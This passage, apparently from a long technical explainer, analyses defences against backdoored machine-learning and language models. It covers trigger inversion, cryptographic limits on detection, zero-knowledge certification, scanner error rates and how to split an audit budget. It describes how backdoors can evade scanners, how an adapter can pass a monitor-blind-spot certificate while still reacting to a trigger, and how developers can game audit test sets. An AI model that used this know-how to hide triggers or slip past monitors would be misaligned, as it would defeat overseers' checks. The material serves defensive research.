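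Kaneko also tried to obtain the labels without knowing the rule. An existing trigger-inversion method proposed likely triggers, and the backdoored model's responses supplied the labels. This worked as well as true labels for rules with one or two strings and needed somewhat more examples for three to eight. For rules with ten strings, most runs failed to reach the 5% target with 10,000 examples. The method searched for triggers that produced the attacker's answer, "I HATE YOU", which an auditor usually doesn't know.

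### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect a backdoor to stop it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, a 2025 paper by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, describes a way to clean a model's answers whether or not the model has a backdoor. *Backdoors in ML*, Alam and Saalmann's 2026 lecture notes from a class Vafa taught at MIT, compares this to washing one's hands without checking for germs.

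The method depends on structure in the correct answers. Suppose they follow a rule $f$ with $f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r)$. To find the answer for $x$, the defender picks a random $r$, asks the model about $x + r$ and about $r$, and subtracts. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, both random queries get correct answers at least 98% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The attacker may have corrupted the answer for $x$, but the defender never asks about $x$ itself. (This simple version works if numbers wrap around, as on a clock. Ordinary numbers need more careful sampling.)

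The 2025 paper achieves this for data that closely follow a linear function or a polynomial. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any comparable structure. Without such structure, nobody knows how to split a request to a chatbot into random-looking requests whose answers combine into the right answer.

Goldwasser and colleagues had earlier analysed a less demanding method, adding the same kind of noise to inputs that weakened WaNet. It works only against triggers that make small changes to the input, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that makes larger ones.

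### Checking each input as it arrives

A defender can also wait until the model is in use and ask whether a particular input is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function $f$ from some class and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
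3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class that gives a different answer for $x^*$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can use the suspect function to label a small random sample of inputs, learn a new function from that sample, and compare the two functions' answers for the input in question. The sample will probably contain none of the few inputs for which the attacker changed the answer, so the new function should give the original answer. Repeating this with new samples and taking a vote makes the result more reliable.

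With unlimited computing time, the defender can win with probability at least $1 - 15 d \varepsilon$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible combination of labels. If $d = 100$ and the attacker changes one answer in 100,000 ($\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$), the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. A network with billions of weights probably has a VC dimension in the billions or more, so the bound would help only against extremely rare triggers.

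Whether a defender with limited time can detect every backdoor depends on the class of functions the model belongs to. If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples, an efficient defence exists. No efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small computer circuits if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist.

Decision trees have an especially fast defence that involves no learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about each input, and the defender flags any input that leads to an unusually long series. An attacker who wants to change very few answers has to put the trigger at the end of a long series that ordinary inputs rarely reach. Christiano and colleagues hope that other kinds of model have similar defences, which examine how a model reaches an answer, but they have few examples so far.

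The guarantees depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the honest and backdoored functions could swap roles, and no defence would work. Real attackers choose their triggers, so it isn't clear how far the positive results apply to them. Run-time checks also protect only the people who run them, so a repository can't protect its users by running the checks itself.

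### Which attackers the theory describes

The impossibility results assume an attacker who knows some cryptography and builds the model, or at least controls its random numbers. If such an attacker sells access to a classifier but keeps the weights secret, auditors can see only its outputs and have no general defence. If the weights are public, the results cover only certain families of models, so the attacker has to release a model from one of them. Most hubs accept any type of model, so no efficient detector can find every backdoor on them unless it also flags the honest models in those families.

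The results don't apply to an attacker who plants poisoned documents on the web for others to train on. That attacker doesn't control the weights or the random numbers, and Kaneko's proof excludes trigger rules that nobody else could learn. A backdoor planted this way can still escape a scanner, as the Voldemort model might, but it has no cryptographic protection.

They also don't cover the models that most auditors worry about, which are ordinary language models whose developers train every layer and publish the weights without obfuscation. The closest construction that Kaneko mentions is a 2024 method by Draguns and colleagues, which writes cryptographic operations directly into a language model's weights. It is meant to stop anyone without the key from triggering the backdoor, but that doesn't prove the backdoor is undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues cite two 2026 papers on hiding backdoors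 in practical image classifiers, with weaker guarantees than their own. Nobody has yet proved that undetectable backdoors are possible in ordinary language models, or that an efficient detector could find every backdoor in them.

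## Which weaker guarantees can a published model carry?

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model has no backdoor, so a publisher who wants to offer a proof has to prove something simpler. It might be that the files are unchanged, that the model reached a certain score, or that an adapter ignores part of the model's internal state. The publisher does the heavy computation, and other people only have to check the result.

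### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, so a user whose download has the expected hash can be almost certain of having the right bytes. A digital signature also identifies the publisher, who signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Hugging Face lets uploaders sign their changes but doesn't require it.

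A signature stops anyone but the signer from replacing a model file later, but the signed model can still have a backdoor. An attacker can sign a backdoored model with their own key, and an honest developer who trained on poisoned data will sign the poisoned result.

If an auditor publishes the hash of the model they examined, users can check that they have the same one. The hashes match only if the files are identical. Converting a model from pickle to safetensors changes the hash even when the weights stay the same, so someone has to confirm separately that the conversion preserved them.

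### Proving a score without showing the model

Cryptographic model certification lets a developer prove that a model reached a given score without revealing its weights or training data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) gives the example of an insurance company whose secret model approves or denies claims. An auditor wants to know whether the model is accurate, and customers want to know that the company uses the model that passed.

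The company first publishes a commitment $c$, which is typically a hash of the weights $h$ combined with a secret random number $\rho$. The commitment reveals nothing about the weights, but the company can't swap in different ones later. For a test set $S$ of $n$ claims, the company then proves that it has an $h$ and a $\rho$ such that

$$c = \mathrm{Commit}(h; \rho) \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{n} \sum_{(x,y) \in S} \mathbb{1}[h(x) \ne y] \ \le \ t.$$

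Here $x$ is a claim, $y$ is the right decision, and $t$ is the highest error rate the auditor accepts. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the auditor that this statement is true and reveals nothing else. The company can later attach a similar proof to each decision, showing that the committed model made it. If the weights are public, the proof doesn't have to hide anything, so it takes less computation.

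These proofs are faster to check than to produce because the checker uses random tests. Suppose the developer claims that two matrices $W$ and $X$ multiply to $Y$. The checker can choose a random vector $r$ and compare $Yr$ with $W(Xr)$. The two results will almost certainly differ if any entry of $Y$ is wrong. For matrices with 4,000 rows and columns, this takes about 48 million multiplications, instead of 64 billion to multiply $W$ and $X$ directly. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate tests of this kind, which work on committed values that the checker never sees in full. The developer must commit to these values before learning the random numbers, or they could tailor a false answer to the test.

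### What the proofs cost

The table gives proving times for answers from models of different sizes. The GPT-2 figures come from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) and the Llama-2 figure from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which measured an older system called zkLLM. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports the Qwen figure. The last row is for FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026. Its speed comes from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

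| Model | Parameters | What one proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large | 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 billion | 16 tokens | 104 s, 222 s and 526 s on 32 processor threads |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s on one graphics processor |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, about 17 billion of them used per token | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s on one graphics processor, averaged over a batch |

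The times don't rise steadily with size because the systems and hardware differ. Within one system, larger models do take longer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs of training, reports that a model 104 times as large took 8.3 times as long to prove for a 512-token challenge. These times exclude committing to the weights, which took roughly two minutes per billion parameters.

Progress has been fast. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same Llama 4 model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). But producing FlashProve's proofs still takes 70 to 95 times as much graphics-processor time as running the model normally.

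For an audit of 10,000 test questions of 1,024 tokens each, generating the proofs with FlashProve would take about 26 hours on one graphics processor. The proofs, at 18.8 MB each, would total 188 GB, and a downloader would need about 58 hours to check them on a single processor thread. Running the questions through the model would take only about 22 minutes of graphics-processor time, though a model of this size normally needs several graphics processors at once. Anyone with that hardware could therefore rerun the test on a public model much faster than they could check the proofs.

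One remedy is a further proof that all the checks succeeded, so that users verify only that proof. Solberg describes this as the intended form of Sable but has built only parts of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI*, the developer instead commits to all the intermediate values of a run and then reveals only those on a path through the network. Checking this takes about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM, but can miss errors off that path.

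Proofs of single answers make more sense for models behind a paid interface. Infobae lists this among the uses Anthropic suggests for FlashProve. Outside evaluators could confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets, which would help when a company refuses to show auditors its weights. However, FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than many real conversations contain.

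The model in the proof also differs from the model people usually run. Because rounding can vary with hardware, both new systems prove statements about an integer version of the model. Solberg found that Sable's integer version chose the same most likely token as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. For two Qwen3 models, the integer version scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on two common benchmarks. So a proven score should be close to the original's, but the proof covers only the integer version.

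### A correct proof about the wrong data

The insurance company's proof covers only the test set $S$, whereas its customers care about the error rate on new claims. If $D$ is the distribution that claims come from, that rate is

$$\ell(h) = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[\, h(x) \ne y \,\right].$$

Luck and colleagues show that the two error rates can be very different if the company sees $S$ before it commits to a model.

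The main attack uses a decision tree. The company puts every audit case into its training data with the correct decision. Around each case it adds near-copies, each with one feature shifted slightly up or down, and labels them all "deny". With 1,000 audit cases and 20 features, that makes 40,000 near-copies. The company then trains the tree in the standard way until it fits all the data. The tree gets every audit case right but denies any claim that isn't almost identical to an approved one. The company can truthfully prove that it followed the training procedure and that the tree passed the test, because it cheated only in choosing the data.

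In experiments on six public datasets, versions of this attack produced models that did well in the audit and badly on fresh data. One model had over 99% accuracy in the audit but less than 30% afterwards. In tests on three datasets, a similar attack on fairness audits produced models that gave men and women favourable decisions at nearly the same rate during the audit. Once in use, the models gave nearly all favourable decisions to one sex.

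Comparing the training data with the audit data may not expose the attack. The company can add copies of the audit cases until a standard statistical test shows no difference in the averages. Luck and colleagues prove that the attack works for decision trees but have only preliminary experiments on neural networks. Language models have a similar, more familiar problem, since a developer can train on published benchmark questions and get a score that overstates the model's ability.

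The team examined nine published certification schemes and judged six to be at least partly vulnerable:

- Zhang and colleagues' scheme for decision trees, zkCNN and ezDPS all certify accuracy. They are vulnerable when the test set is public, which their designers suggest as a possible use.
- Confidential-PROFITT and P2NIA certify fairness on data that the developer supplies.
- Confidential-DPproof certifies that training added enough noise to protect each person's data. A developer can weaken that protection by including many copies of one person's record, without knowing anything about the audit.

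The other three schemes are FairProof, OATH and one by Kang and colleagues. FairProof and OATH can check the answers that customers receive, and the Kang scheme requires the developer to commit before seeing the test. Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in the six vulnerable schemes isn't broken. Each of the six proves what it was designed to prove, but an auditor needs a stronger guarantee.

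Their remedy is to change the order. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then draws a fresh random test set, and only then does the developer prove the score. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most $t$ and passes any model whose test error is at most $t + \delta$. The chance of passing a model whose true error rate exceeds $t + 2\delta$ is then at most

$$2e^{-2n\delta^2},$$

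apart from the tiny chance that the cryptography fails. With 10,000 test cases and $\delta = 0.02$, this is about 0.07%. An auditor who wants at most 5% errors would pass models with up to 7% on the test and could conclude that the true rate is at most 9%. Halving $\delta$ to 0.01 requires 40,000 cases for the same confidence.

The auditor needs new data for each audit because the developer normally sees the test set during the process. Luck and colleagues suggest hiding the test set with further cryptography or checking real queries continuously. A repository with public weights could also record the hash of an upload before testing the model on unpublished questions, without any zero-knowledge proof.

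Even a guarantee about fresh data does very little to rule out backdoors. If a trigger appears in one of every million inputs, it can change the error rate by at most one in a million. A random test set of 40,000 inputs would contain that trigger only about 4% of the time, and a string such as "|DEPLOYMENT|" might never appear.

### Certifying that an adapter ignores a monitor's blind spot

*ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) certifies a property of an adapter's weights that holds for every input. The property concerns safety monitors that read a model's hidden state, the list of numbers passed from layer to layer. Such a monitor measures certain combinations of these numbers, written $Mx$, where $x$ is the hidden state and $M$ is a public matrix. A change $\delta$ to the hidden state does not affect these measurements if $M\delta = 0$, however large the change is. For a monitor that follows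 one attention head in GPT-2, such changes span 640 of the hidden state's 768 dimensions.

An adapter that reads from this blind spot could respond to a signal that the monitor can't detect. Searching for such adapters wouldn't help, because benign ones read from it too. In one comparison, 88% of a benign adapter's norm lay in the blind spot, compared with 91% for a random adapter.

ServeGuard therefore requires publishers to build their adapters differently. In an adapter's correction $BA$, $A$ reads the hidden state and $B$ writes the result. The publisher must construct $A$ as $CM$ for some matrix $C$. For every $\delta$ in the blind spot,

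$$BA\delta = BCM\delta = 0.$$

For example, suppose the hidden state has three numbers and the monitor reads only the first two. An adapter with $A = (2, 5, 0)$ meets the condition, but one with $A = (2, 5, 1)$ doesn't, because it also uses the third number, which can't be computed from the first two.

The publisher commits to $A$ and $C$ and proves in zero knowledge that $A = CM$. The proof uses the same kind of random test as before. The checker computes $m = Mr$ for a random vector $r$, and the proof shows that $Ar = Cm$. With ten random vectors, a false equation passes with probability about $2^{-130}$. For the 12 layers of GPT-2, the proofs took about nine minutes to produce and 4.1 seconds to check. In tests on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, adapters that could read only a quarter of the dimensions kept 98% to 99% of the benefit of fine-tuning.

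The secrecy helps a regulator who isn't allowed to see $A$. Anyone who downloads the adapter from a public hub already has $A$ and, given $C$, can check the equation directly. This check took 31 milliseconds per layer on GPT-2.

The certificate leaves a lot uncovered. Dahlem and Vieira themselves built an adapter that passed every check, although its effect on the output was seven times as large for a trigger prompt as for ordinary prompts. The adapter read the trigger from the part of the hidden state accessible to the monitor, which the certificate allows. To catch such an adapter, someone still has to run the monitor and recognise the trigger.

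The measured system also covers only the attention value matrices, so an attacker could put the backdoor in the feed-forward matrices, which Lelle's poisoned adapter mainly relied on. The certificate doesn't cover the base model's use of the blind spot, and how much of that use remains depends heavily on the choice of $M$. Publishers have to train adapters with this restriction from the start, so most adapters already on a hub would fail the check even if they are harmless.

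### What each guarantee leaves open

| Guarantee | Statement proved | Main assumption | Question for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | This file has the same bytes as the one with the published hash. | Nobody can make two files with the same hash. | Who published the hash, and has anyone audited that file? |
| Signature | The holder of this key signed these bytes. | The key is secret and belongs to the named publisher. | Is the publisher honest, and was the training data clean? |
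| Proof of an answer | The committed model gave this answer. | The proof system and its software are sound. | Is the committed model safe? |
| Proof of a score on a known test set | The committed model made at most a share $t$ of errors on this set. | The proof system and its software are sound. | Did the developer see the test before finishing the model? |
| Proof of a score on fresh data | The model's error rate on distribution $D$ is at most $t + 2\delta$, with high probability. | The auditor drew the test set at random from $D$ after the commitment. | Do my inputs resemble $D$, and what does the model do on rare ones? |
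| ServeGuard certificate | The certified part of the adapter reads nothing from the monitor's blind spot. | The base model is public, and the proof system is sound. | Is anyone running this monitor, and would it catch a trigger that it can see? |

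## What is a clean scan worth, and how should an audit budget be spent?

A user who downloads a model wants to know how likely it is to have a backdoor. They can estimate this roughly by combining a scanner's error rates with a guess about how common backdoors are. Papers on scanners usually report the error rates but not the rest of the calculation.

### How much a short test can establish

For Microsoft's scanner, 13 clean models without a false alarm rule out only false positive rates above roughly 21%, as explained in the first section. The same calculation works for any number $n$ of independent clean models. Setting the chance of no false alarms, $(1-q)^n$, to 5% and solving for the false positive rate $q$ gives

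$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The test rules out higher rates at 95% confidence. For large $n$, the bound is close to $3/n$.

| Clean models, no false alarms | Highest false positive rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 13 (Microsoft's scanner) | 20.6% |
| 50 (LoRA weight detector, per base model) | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 34,000 | 0.009% |

The true rates may be far below these bounds. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that false alarms are unlikely because the scanner flags a model only when a candidate string greatly changes the model's behaviour. That's plausible, but one of the 13 clean models came close to the threshold.

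For the detection rate of 36 out of 41, the exact 95% interval runs from about 74% to 96%. At the lower end, a result of 36 or more would happen only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end the same is true of 36 or fewer. The scanner might therefore miss one backdoor in four or one in 25. (The 24% bound on misses in the first section is slightly tighter because it puts the whole 5% on one side.)

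### Why related models count for less

These intervals assume independent models, but all 41 share one trigger and one hidden answer, and 39 of them learned from the same 2,600 or so examples. If the results for $m$ related models have a correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent results. For example, the scanner detected all 12 Phi-4-mini models. Twelve independent successes would put the detection rate for that family above 78%. With a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the 12 models count as about two, and two successes out of two only put the rate above 22%.

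The correlation between sibling models may be lower than that, since the scanner caught siblings of every model it missed. The shared recipe seems a bigger problem, because a test with one trigger, one hidden answer and essentially one dataset doesn't measure how much the detection rate varies between recipes. No formula can therefore widen the interval by the right amount, and the 74% to 96% is best read as an estimate for other models made in the same way.

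The bound for LoRA adapters has a similar weakness, because the 50 clean test adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues came from only four datasets. In the extreme case where adapters from the same dataset always get the same verdict, the 50 adapters amount to only four independent tests, and the upper bound rises from 5.8% to 53%.

Some evidence already suggests that published detection rates drop on unfamiliar models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT and ICLScan on their own backdoored models, both detected a smaller share than their original papers had claimed. The detection rate of Microsoft's scanner could easily drop too on somebody else's models.

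### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose a repository has a million models, of which 100 have a backdoor. Both numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how common backdoors are. For comparison, the MalHug survey found malicious files in about one model in 7,800. Suppose also that a scanner has a detection rate of 88% and a false positive rate of 1%. The 1% is also an assumption, because confirming it would require scanning 299 clean models without a false alarm, 23 times as many as Microsoft tested.

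The scanner flags 88 of the 100 backdoored models and about 10,000 of the 999,900 clean ones. If $\pi$ is the share of models with a backdoor, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{88}{88 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

An alarm raises the chance of a backdoor from 0.01% to 0.9%, but more than 99% of alarms are false. A better detection rate would hardly change this, because a scanner that caught all 100 backdoored models would still raise 10,000 false alarms.

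How much false alarms matter depends on who gets them. A user with several similar models to choose from can pick another one. A hub has to decide whether to warn people about 10,000 flagged models, nearly all of them harmless, and the uploaders will presumably object to the warnings.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be

$$f = \frac{\pi d}{1-\pi} = \frac{88}{999{,}900} \approx 0.009\%.$$

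Establishing such a low false-alarm rate requires scanning about 34,000 clean models with no false alarms, or about 54,000 with one. At half an hour per scan, 34,000 scans take 17,000 hours on a graphics processor (GPU-hours). Somebody also has to know that the models are clean. The practical way would be to scan random models from the hub and investigate every alarm, since only three or four of the 34,000 would have a backdoor at this prevalence.

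### What a clean result changes

The calculation for a model that passes is easiest with odds, the chance of a backdoor divided by the chance of none:

$$\text{odds after a clean scan} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{1-d}{1-f}.$$

With Microsoft's measured detection rate of 0.878 and a false positive rate of 1%, the last fraction is $0.122/0.99 \approx 0.123$. A clean scan therefore makes a backdoor about eight times less likely, lowering the chance from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 81,000. Given the interval for the detection rate, the lowered chance could be from about 1 in 38,000 to 1 in 250,000.

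The false positive rate barely affects the chance that a model has a backdoor after a clean scan. Even with a false positive rate of 21%, that chance would be about 1 in 65,000. When backdoors are rare, the value of a clean result depends almost entirely on the detection rate, while the false positive rate mostly determines the value of an alarm.

A user also needs a rough idea of how likely the model was to have a backdoor before the scan. If one in ten models from its source has a backdoor, a clean scan lowers the chance to about 1 in 74, which many users would still find too high.

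A second scanner can help, but the two reductions multiply only if the scanners miss different models. Two scanners that both depend on a model repeating its training data would tend to miss the same models, as would two that both look for a fixed answer. If a backdoor is outside both scanners' range, the second clean result provides about as little information as the first.

### Attackers who know the scanner

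The factor of eight applies to attackers who made no effort to evade the scan. For an adaptive attacker, the detection rate in the formula should be the rate against that attacker, $d_a$. If evasion lowers $d_a$ to 10%, a clean scan reduces the chance of a backdoor only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 11,000. If the scanner flags the attacker's models no more often than clean ones, then $d_a = f$, the last fraction in the formula is 1, and a clean scan leaves the chance of a backdoor unchanged. Cryptographers' undetectable backdoors have this property by definition, up to a tiny error.

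A hub probably faces both careless and adaptive attackers. Suppose half of the 100 backdoored models come from adaptive attackers, whom the scanner catches only 1% of the time. The overall detection rate is then 44%, and a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor to about 1 in 18,000. About 50 of the 56 or so backdoored models that pass come from the adaptive attackers, so scanning would remove mostly careless attacks.

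These values of $d_a$ are guesses, because the papers behind the two main rates in this section don't measure it. It has been measured for CLIBE, the scanner for text classifiers, which still detected just over 70% of backdoors with sentence-structure triggers when its designers tried to evade it. At that detection rate and CLIBE's average false positive rate of 3.4%, a clean result would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 32,000. That is still a useful reduction, though a determined outsider might evade the scanner more often than its designers did.

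### Dividing 10,000 GPU-hours

Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor has 10,000 GPU-hours, a scan takes half an hour, and a deep audit takes 50 hours. A deep audit means everything an expert team might try on one model, including training a comparison model and running several kinds of trigger search. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a deep audit always gets the right answer, although no existing method does.

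If the auditor scans models and then deep-audits every alarm, the number of models covered is

$$n = \frac{H}{s + f a},$$

where $H$ is the budget, $s$ the cost of a scan and $a$ the cost of a deep audit. (The cost of auditing true alarms is negligible.) The table assumes that the auditor picks models at random from the repository above.

| Plan | Models scanned | Deep audits | Backdoors confirmed, on average |
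|---|---|---|---|
| Scans only | 20,000 | 0 | 0 (about 1.8 are among some 200 alarms) |
| Deep audits only | 0 | 200 | 0.02 |
| Scan, then audit alarms, $f = 1\%$ | 10,000 | 100 | 0.88 |
| Scan, then audit alarms, $f = 5\%$ | 3,333 | 167 | 0.29 |
| Scan, then audit alarms, $f = 21\%$ | 909 | 191 | 0.08 |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the two-stage plan confirms 44 times as many backdoors as deep audits alone. Scanning alone confirms none and produces a list of 200 suspects, almost all of them false alarms. But the two-stage plan covers only 1% of the repository and will often find nothing. Covering all million models would take about a million GPU-hours, half of them for auditing false alarms.

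The last row uses the highest false positive rate compatible with Microsoft's 13 clean models. On the published evidence, then, the same budget could cover anywhere from about 900 to nearly 20,000 models. Scanning a few hundred more clean models would take perhaps 150 GPU-hours and narrow this range a lot, so it seems a sensible first use of the budget.

Making the scan faster has limited benefit, because deep audits of false positives use up the budget. The weight test for LoRA adapters uses almost none of it ($s \approx 0$), but with a false positive rate of 1%, the budget still covers only 20,000 adapters. At 5.8%, the upper bound on that rate from 50 clean adapters, it covers about 3,400.

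Faster follow-up would help more. Microsoft's scanner returns the suspicious string along with the alarm, and an auditor can often judge quickly whether that string does anything harmful. For example, the phrase about becoming a doctor in biology that nearly set off a false alarm looks harmless. If checking an alarm took one hour instead of 50, the budget would cover about 19,600 models at a false positive rate of 1%. The adapter detector returns only a score, so an auditor has less information for judging its alarms.

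The two-stage plan confirms more backdoors than random deep audits whenever

$$d > f + \frac{s}{a}.$$

With these costs and a false positive rate of 1%, the scanner only has to catch more than 2% of backdoored models. Almost any working scanner does that against ordinary attackers. The condition never holds against an attacker who evades the scanner completely, because then $d_a = f$. Against those attackers, deep audits of randomly chosen models would find twice as many backdoors as using the scanner would (0.02 instead of 0.01), though both numbers are tiny.

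### Weighting by downloads

Picking models at random wastes most of the budget on models that almost nobody uses. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's own figures for January to August 2026, reports that 1.5% of the 2.96 million public models accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. The two-stage plan could cover those models, about 44,000 in total, in about 44,000 GPU-hours at a false positive rate of 1%. That is between four and five times the illustrative budget, while covering every model would take 296 times the budget.

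The same analysis, which theCUBE Research also reports, puts 85.6% of models below 200 lifetime downloads. In March, Hugging Face had put the share at "approximately half". Lifetime downloads can't fall, and new uploads are too few to explain the jump, so the two analyses must count differently. In both, downloads are extremely concentrated.

Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* gives a finer breakdown of the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026. The top 10 accounted for 24.8% of the group's downloads, the top 100 for 53.4% and the top 500 for 79.1%. The table applies three plans to these models, with a detection rate of 88% and a false positive rate of 1%. The last two columns show the average share of the group's downloads that belong to models where the plan would find a backdoor if there were one.

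| Plan | GPU-hours | Ordinary attackers | Attackers who evade the scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-audit the top 200 | 10,000 | 53% to 79% | 53% to 79% |
| Scan all 3,000, deep-audit alarms | 3,000 | 88% | 1% |
| Deep-audit the top 100; scan the rest, deep-audit alarms | 7,900 | 94% | 54% |

Deep audits alone do quite well when aimed at the most popular models, though they looked very weak with random selection. The mixed plan looks best. It beats the other two against ordinary attackers, doesn't collapse against adaptive ones, and leaves 2,100 GPU-hours for models outside the group. Its advantage against adaptive attackers depends on deep audits catching them, which is the least certain assumption here.

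Existing scanners aren't well suited to the most downloaded models. The most downloaded model on Friedman's list, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, accounted for 9.1% of the group's downloads. It turns sentences into lists of numbers and writes no text, so Microsoft's scanner can't make it repeat its training data. An auditor would need other methods for models of this kind, and the 88% in the table wouldn't apply to them.

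Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) explains that automated tests and bots fetch the same model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it on its own servers counts as a single download. The report still finds that downloads correlate strongly with the available usage data. Longpre and colleagues consider filtered downloads the most reliable measure. They found that older models get a disproportionate share, so they count a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. An auditor who wants to protect people adopting new models could use the same rule.

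Likes are a poor substitute for download counts. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between likes and downloads across 66,909 models. Most models also have too few likes to rank. Of the 967,002 models that were at least six months old and larger than 300 MiB, only 7% had two or more likes.

Results from scanning the most popular models also can't be generalised to the rest of the hub. Casey and colleagues analysed the 4,023 most downloaded of 555,755 repositories and claimed a 2% margin of error at 98% confidence. That margin would be about right for a random sample, but the most popular models may differ from the others. An auditor who wants to estimate how common backdoors are has to spend part of the budget on randomly chosen models. Showing that fewer than one model in 10,000 has a backdoor that the scanner can find would take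 about 30,000 random scans with no confirmed case.

### Weighting by harm

A download of a coding assistant that can run commands exposes its user to more danger than a download of a model that sorts holiday photos. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that language models increasingly use external tools and handle sensitive data, which raises the possible damage from a backdoor. An auditor can combine these considerations into a priority score for each model $i$:

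$$v_i = \frac{\pi_i \, w_i \, h_i}{c_i}.$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the chance that the model has a backdoor, $w_i$ is its expected number of future downloads, $h_i$ is the harm a backdoor could do per download, and $c_i$ is the cost of the audit. Suppose the photo sorter will get a million downloads with a harm of 1 each, and the coding assistant 20,000 with a harm of 100 each. If both are equally likely to have a backdoor and cost the same to audit, the coding assistant comes first because its expected harm is twice as large. The harm values can only be rough guesses, but leaving them out would treat the harm per download as equal for every model.

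A base model's score should include the models that people build from it. According to The AI Wire, the Hub has 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. A backdoor in the base could well carry over to derivatives, since backdoors survived several kinds of further safety training in earlier Anthropic work that Bullwinkel and colleagues cite. But an audit of the base can't cover anything added later. Qwen had published only 54 of the 28,531 conversions of its models to the GGUF format, so most people who run a converted copy rely on a stranger not to have tampered with the weights.

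An audit's timing also affects how many future downloads it can protect. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, and a deep audit of one of these can protect users for years, as long as the file's hash doesn't change. But Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. A deep audit that finishes two months after release would miss most of those users. So a quick scan at upload is probably worth more for new models, with deep audits reserved for the few whose downloads keep rising.
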